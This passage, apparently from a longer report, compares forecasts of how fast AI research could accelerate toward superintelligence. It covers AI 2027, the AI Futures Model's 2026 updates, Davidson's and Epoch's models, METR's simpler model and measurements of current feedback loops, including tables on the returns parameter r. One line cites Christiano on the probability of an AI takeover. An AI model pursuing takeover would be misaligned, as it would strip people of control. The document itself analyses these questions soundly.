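Lifland raised his two values by about 10% and 8%, which removed most of the slowdown from one doubling to the next. The values for Kokotajlo and Halstead, who joined the forecasts with this update, are past the threshold at which each doubling becomes faster than the last. Their true figures could be different, because β may vary between forecasters. When Jaffe and Sherburn ran the model before adding their own estimate of taste, 51% of simulations accelerated from taste alone, so the median was almost exactly at the threshold.

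Halstead also adjusted the time from AC to TED-AI by hand to allow for AI's effect on chip production. Each run had an equal chance of being capped at two years, five years, ten years or not at all. Half of the runs that would have lasted more than five years still do, although he says a full account of hardware automation would make takeoffs that long quite unlikely.

He also gave a quarter of the runs a minimum of six months, to allow for steps that can't happen at the same time. Real AI research has many more interacting stages than the model includes, and he expects this to matter most in very short takeoffs. The team had only just noticed that it had left out retraining, and warned that it might have missed similar delays.

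From August on, all the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as technically feasible. They leave out deliberate pauses and government limits, so they aren't plain predictions of when each milestone will arrive.

### The November 2026 reversal

METR's report on Anthropic changed the team's views within days. On 10 November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, slightly below the 1.8 calculated earlier from METR's report. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, progress is 2^0.8, or about 1.74, times as fast.

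Less than three months earlier, their own model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November, even with Kokotajlo's settings, which were the most aggressive on the team.

All of them now expect an SAR to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post that Zvi quotes, and Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of an SAR before 2029. They also put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35 to 65%.

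Those date forecasts also suggest a short takeoff. If an SAR arrives around the middle of 2027, it has only about six months to become a TED-AI before the year ends. The team must therefore think this step has a good chance of taking half a year or less. AI 2027's median was nine months from its stronger SAR to full superintelligence, so the new view is roughly as fast as the original.

The team used several methods to date the SAR:

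| Method | SAR arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much staff say AI helps them | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in software uplift per point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the AI Futures Model and keep only the runs in which AI speeds up progress 1.7 times by November 2026 | February 2027 |

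The first three methods are conservative in that they ignore any further acceleration from automation. Most of them also depend on Anthropic's recent progress or on its staff's reports, so if Anthropic had an unusually good year for other reasons, several would be wrong at once.

The filtered model gives the earliest date because it includes further automation and because the runs it keeps start from a stronger position. In the median of these runs, AI's research taste already equals a median researcher's in September 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn's results make that conceivable but can't confirm it, because their problems were tidy and quickly scored. The predicted date moved later when Lifland and colleagues also required that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.2 in May. They explain that this extra condition implies slower growth than is typical of runs filtered only on November.

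Filtering also increases the effect of the correlation described above. The few surviving runs are those in which automation has unusually strong effects, and in this model such runs usually have a fast takeoff as well. Inferring a fast takeoff from them is reasonable if METR's estimate is right and the model's structure is sound. But a result to which the model assigned such a low probability is also a reason to question that structure. Lifland and colleagues examined whether different parameters or a different design could explain the miss, and reached no firm conclusion.

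A lot also depends on METR's attribution of 80% of the current acceleration to AI. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it had lasted. If AI accounted for only 40% of a doubling, the same calculation would give an acceleration of about 1.3 instead of 1.7, which is much closer to what the model predicted.

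Zvi agrees with the direction of the update but thinks some people are taking it too far. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He argues that much of the change was overdue, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing their own acceleration for months.

Naam also applies his objection about real-world work to the team's recent forecasts. A model that converts test scores into research taste, and research taste into speed, would overestimate the speed of the takeoff if those scores don't carry over to ordinary research.

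## What do other models of takeoff predict?

Other forecasters have modelled the same feedback loop between AI and AI research. They disagree about whether the loop can keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips, and about how far software can improve. AI 2027's forecast holds only if the loop can keep accelerating without more chips and software can improve a great deal.

### How far can software improve?

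The forecast most closely related to AI 2027's is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson designed its economic model to cover only the years in which AI takes over a growing share of the work. A separate part of the report predicts what follows. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, that part gives a 65% chance that software progress would accelerate without more chips. In the median case where this happens, effective compute rises 100- to 1,000-fold.

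Drawing on Davidson's unpublished work, Kokotajlo and Lifland reported a 50% chance that fully automated research would compress three years of normal AI progress into one. Davidson equates three years of normal progress with a roughly 1,000- to 10,000-fold increase in effective compute. A few months after that report, Davidson and Houlden returned to the question in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

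GATE, a model that Epoch AI built on Davidson's, focuses on automation in the wider economy. By default, it lets software become at most 10,000 times as efficient as today's, compared with 10^12 times in Davidson's model. Kokotajlo and Lifland consider Epoch's limit far too low, and recent progress supports their view. Cunningham and colleagues note that the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. At that pace, software would reach GATE's limit in about ten years, even without an intelligence explosion.

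These gains are measured in effective compute, while AI 2027's takeoff ends when AI reaches a certain level of ability. The AI Futures Model can be used to convert roughly between the two. With Lifland's original medians, a tenfold gain in effective compute makes an AI's research taste 1.77 times as good.

| Gain in software efficiency | Source of the figure | Improvement in research taste |
|---|---|---|
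| 100 to 1,000 times | Davidson's median explosion (2023) | 3 to 6 times |
| 1,000 to 10,000 times | Three years of normal progress, by Davidson's count | 6 to 10 times |
| 10,000 times | GATE's default limit | 10 times |
| 10^12 times | Davidson's default limit | 950 times |

AI 2027's multiplier rises tenfold between the superhuman AI researcher (SAR) and the superintelligent AI researcher (SIAR), and 80-fold between the SAR and artificial superintelligence (ASI). If better taste has to produce the whole increase, Davidson's median explosion would end before producing an SIAR. An 80-fold improvement would require efficiency to rise about 50 million-fold, or about 100,000-fold with Kokotajlo's more aggressive values from August 2026. Someone could therefore agree with AI 2027 that software progress will accelerate and still expect it to stop well short of superintelligence until the company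 gets more chips.

### What is at stake in the dispute over *r*?

Kokotajlo and Lifland give 4 as their median for the returns parameter, *r*. In 2022, Davidson's best guess was 2, and he later estimated 1.2.

AI 2027's calculation effectively uses lower values, 2.77 and 1.56 at different points, so the gap is smaller than it looks. The average from the SAR to ASI is about 2.0, which matches Davidson's older guess.

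Suppose an SAR starts with AI 2027's multiplier of 25 after 15 years of research, and *r* stays constant until the multiplier reaches 2,000. Total research has to grow by a factor of *X* = 80^(1/*r*), and this takes

(15/25) × (1 − *X*^(1 − *r*)) / (*r* − 1)

calendar years. When *r* is exactly 1, the formula becomes (15/25) × ln 80.

| *r* | Growth in total research needed | Calendar years from SAR to ASI |
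|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 times | 0.2 |
| 2 | 9 times | 0.5 |
| 1.2 | 39 times | 1.6 |
| 1 | 80 times | 2.6 |
| 0.8 | 240 times | 6 |
| 0.6 | 1,500 times | 26 |

Lowering *r* from AI 2027's 2 to Davidson's 1.2 adds about a year to the predicted takeoff, while lowering it from 1.2 to 0.6 adds more than two decades. The disagreement between AI 2027 and Davidson therefore matters much less than the one between both of them and people who put *r* well below 1.

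The starting speed matters too. If the speedup started at 8, Davidson and Houlden's median, instead of AI 2027's 25, and still rose 80-fold, the 1.6 years would become almost 5.

### Do efficiency gains understate new abilities?

Kokotajlo and Lifland say their *r* is higher than Davidson's because of how he measures progress. He mostly looks at how much less training compute a 2025 algorithm needs to match an AI from 2015, which they call measuring down. Measuring up instead means estimating how much more compute the 2015 algorithm would need to match an AI from 2025. If old algorithms scale badly to new abilities, measuring up gives a much larger number.

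Davidson allows for this by doubling *r*, which Kokotajlo and Lifland think is too little. They concede that measuring up is harder to do.

Estimates of progress at different scales allow a partial test. Cunningham and colleagues cite Gundlach and colleagues (2025), who found that the efficiency of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, grew by a factor of 1.5 a year at small scale and 2.5 a year at the frontier. On a logarithmic scale, frontier progress was about 2.3 times as fast. This difference supports the direction of Kokotajlo and Lifland's argument and suggests that Davidson's doubling is about the right size.

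Cunningham and colleagues also show how to estimate *r* from growth rates. When research effort and efficiency both grow steadily, *r*, the return to research, is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort. They collect further estimates of efficiency from Ho and colleagues (2024), Whitfill and colleagues (2025) and Ho (2026). Staff numbers at leading companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, and chips somewhat faster, so the table shows results for research effort that doubles or triples each year.

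| Estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Return if effort doubles each year | Return if effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small scale | 1.5 times | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier scale | 2.5 times | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Ho and colleagues, pretraining | 3 times | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, all of training | 3.5 times | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Ho, all of training | 10 times | 3.3 | 2.1 |

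An *r* of 4 would require efficiency to grow 16- to 81-fold a year, faster than any of these estimates. An *r* of 2 would require 4- to 9-fold growth, which is within their range. The estimates cover different periods, so the table can't be used to determine *r* exactly. The comparison also somewhat favours AI 2027, because chips were growing along with staff, whereas a company with fixed chips could add only labour.

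Kokotajlo and Lifland go further and suggest that old algorithms might never reach some new abilities, even with infinite compute. Measuring up would then give an infinite gain. This may well be true, but we can infer little from it about how fast research would go. No amount of practice would let a person match a calculator at arithmetic, yet calculators have not made accountants infinitely productive. The argument shows that measuring down can underestimate *r*, but gives no reason to choose 4 over 2.

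### Would AI's value come from research at all?

In AI 2027 and in Davidson's model, more efficient software directly provides more or better AI researchers. In GATE, investors' spending on software research determines how fast software improves. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that this makes takeoff start slightly earlier but proceed less dramatically. Epoch, like Davidson, doesn't claim that its model makes good predictions near or after full automation, so GATE's slower takeoff is weak evidence against the faster one that Kokotajlo and Lifland predict.

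The choice fits a broader view set out for Epoch by Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who expect AI's value to come mainly from doing ordinary work throughout the economy. Economists generally find that research and development explains only about 20% of labour productivity growth, while most of the rest comes from workers having more capital, such as machines and buildings.

Kokotajlo and Lifland accept that most of AI's value may end up coming from outside research, but they expect research to unlock huge capabilities first. The 20% figure for research's contribution to output is compatible with that view, because it describes economies in which research used a small share of workers. It doesn't measure how fast one technology could improve if its research workforce suddenly multiplied.

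Erdil and Barnett's argument about *r*, if correct, would weaken AI 2027's forecast more. They think *r* is near or below 1 after accounting for the need for experiments and data. If it starts above 1, they expect it to fall below 1 soon, leaving a total efficiency gain of less than tenfold. Davidson estimates that a tenfold gain equals only 9 to 12 months of normal progress. AI 2027's takeoff would then end soon after it began, and the company would have to wait for chips or data.

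Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that *r* will probably stay well above 1. They base this mostly on the measuring-up argument. The estimates in the table above are consistent with both positions.

### A simpler model that stops before takeoff

In February 2026, Thomas Kwa published an alternative to the AI Futures Model with 8 parameters instead of 33, in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa built it partly because the larger model's date for the automated coder could move from 2028 to 2049 depending on a single uncertain parameter, which controls how quickly AI's time horizon grows.

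In the simpler model, software efficiency, *S*, improves at the rate

d*S*/d*t* = (*L*/(1 − *f*))^α × *C*^ζ × *S*^(1 − β)

where *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is compute and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. The exponents α and ζ set how much labour and compute matter, and β sets how quickly new ideas become harder to find. As AI takes over tasks, people concentrate on those that remain. With half of the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as much human labour, and with 99% automated it gets 100 times as much.

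In this model, Kwa gives labour only 12 to 35% of the combined weight of labour and compute. Automating 99% of research tasks therefore makes research only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast if the company gets no more chips. AI 2027 estimates a speedup at the top of that range for a superhuman coder (SC) that still needs people to choose the experiments.

METR's model still predicts enormous change, because its compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and more slowly after that. In the median run, AI can do 99% of AI research in 2032. By 2035, research output is 300 to 3,000 times as high as at the start, and in most runs software becomes 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. Many runs therefore exceed GATE's default limit.

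Kwa's assumptions are deliberately cautious. In his model, AI never reaches 100% automation and can't make up for a slow task by doing more of another. He also left out research taste as a separate skill, so he treats the result as a forecast of when an SAR might arrive, not of what happens next. He writes that takeoff could be faster than his model predicts if superhuman taste made research many times more efficient.

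The assumptions also rule out a software intelligence explosion. When AI has automated most tasks, the equivalent of *r* in this model is α*v*/β, where *v* is how quickly gains in ability turn into more automation. This is about 0.1 in the middle of Kwa's parameter ranges, and only 0.78 even with every parameter at its most favourable end. The model therefore isn't independent evidence that takeoff would be slow. Its more useful result is that AI research could become almost fully automated in the early 2030s through growth in chips and ordinary software progress, even if the feedback loop is weak.

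### Are today's feedback loops strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the current feedback loop. They ask whether AI could keep accelerating AI progress with no growth in human staff, chips or any other outside input. The answer depends on the product of three effects: how strongly better AI increases research effort, how strongly research effort improves algorithms, and how strongly better algorithms improve AI. If the product is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself.

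In one model of takeoff, AI's ability is measured in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each further point requires roughly 15% more total research, so each point gained must raise research productivity by at least 15% to keep the next from taking longer. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, the estimated boost since coding agents appeared is about 9% per point.

Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6, while AI 2027 in effect assumes 2 for its later stages. But the 0.6 describes a different situation, in which AIs still mostly assist people. The loop should get stronger as AI takes over tasks that people now do, and Cunningham and colleagues see signs that it already has. Their result is evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration in 2026, but it is much less informative about a company with SARs.

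METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has doubled doesn't contradict these models. Anthropic's staff and chips kept growing during that period, and AI help could speed up progress without making it keep accelerating on its own. The 9% also depends on engineers' estimates of their own gains, and METR's experiments give reason to distrust such estimates. A 2026 note for METR, which shares two authors with the paper, calls the calibration "very loose" and says a rapid and extended acceleration can't be ruled out.

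The paper also describes how an acceleration could start and then stall. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but can't improve the other, training as a whole becomes less than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". They expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures.

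A company's AI progress can also keep accelerating because better AI brings in revenue, which pays for chips and data for the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this already happens at individual companies. So a loop strength below 1 at fixed compute would not by itself mean slow progress at a real company.

### Christiano's comparison with mathematics

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, argued in three public lectures in November 2026 that AI progress could soon become much faster, but he offered no formula. In the first lecture, published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he said that any figure for the risk of an AI takeover is a subjective opinion. The same is true of his forecast of how fast AI will progress.

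His argument relies on an analogy with mathematics. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that AI produced more advances in mathematics in October 2026 than the field had made in the previous decade. He asks what would happen if machine learning advanced as quickly. He grants that machine learning is messier and depends more on compute, but points out that companies are putting far more money and attention into automating it.

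Christiano also cited a test of freelance jobs that take people about ten hours. According to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), the share of these jobs that AIs complete acceptably rose from fewer than 2% to about 40% in a year. Christiano raised his probability of a sustained acceleration from 50% to about two thirds over two months, based on data he described as low-confidence.

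AI's results in mathematics weaken the objection that AIs can't do original research at all. They don't test the objection that fixed computing power would hold AI research back, because mathematical research needs few experiments and doesn't have to wait for training runs. The freelance test shows that AI's gains extend beyond mathematics and coding, though completing a job to a client's specification is still far from choosing a research direction.

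### The models side by side

The predictions in the table start from different points. AI 2027 measures from the SC, Davidson from full automation of AI research, and METR's simpler model from January 2026. They also measure speed differently. Three years of normal progress include growth in staff and chips, so they can't be compared directly with AI 2027's 118 years of research with staff and chips held fixed.

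If research effort normally doubles or triples each year, total research would grow as much in about two to four normal years as it does in AI 2027's 118 years of research. By that rough conversion, AI 2027's takeoff contains a similar number of years of research to Davidson and Houlden's three. AI 2027 predicts that those years will produce much more capable AI, which again reflects the dispute over *r*.

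| Model | What drives progress | Compute | *r* or its equivalent | Predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's takeoff forecast (2025) | AI labour, then better research taste | Fixed | 4 stated; about 2 in effect | SC to ASI in about a year |
| Davidson (2023), after full automation | AI labour improving software | Fixed | 2 | 65% chance of acceleration, with a median gain of 100 to 1,000 times |
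| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | AI labour improving software | Fixed | 1.2 | 50% chance of three years' progress in one, by an estimate from before publication |
| GATE (2025) | Investment in research and automation | Grows with investment | Near or below 1 in Erdil and Barnett's view | Slower than Davidson's; not meant for the period after full automation |
| METR's simpler model (2026) | Growing compute and gradual automation | Grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more slowly | At most 0.78 | 99% of AI research automated in 2032; no takeoff forecast |
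| Cunningham and colleagues (2026) | AI's current help with research | Fixed in the main test | About 0.6 | No self-sustaining acceleration yet |
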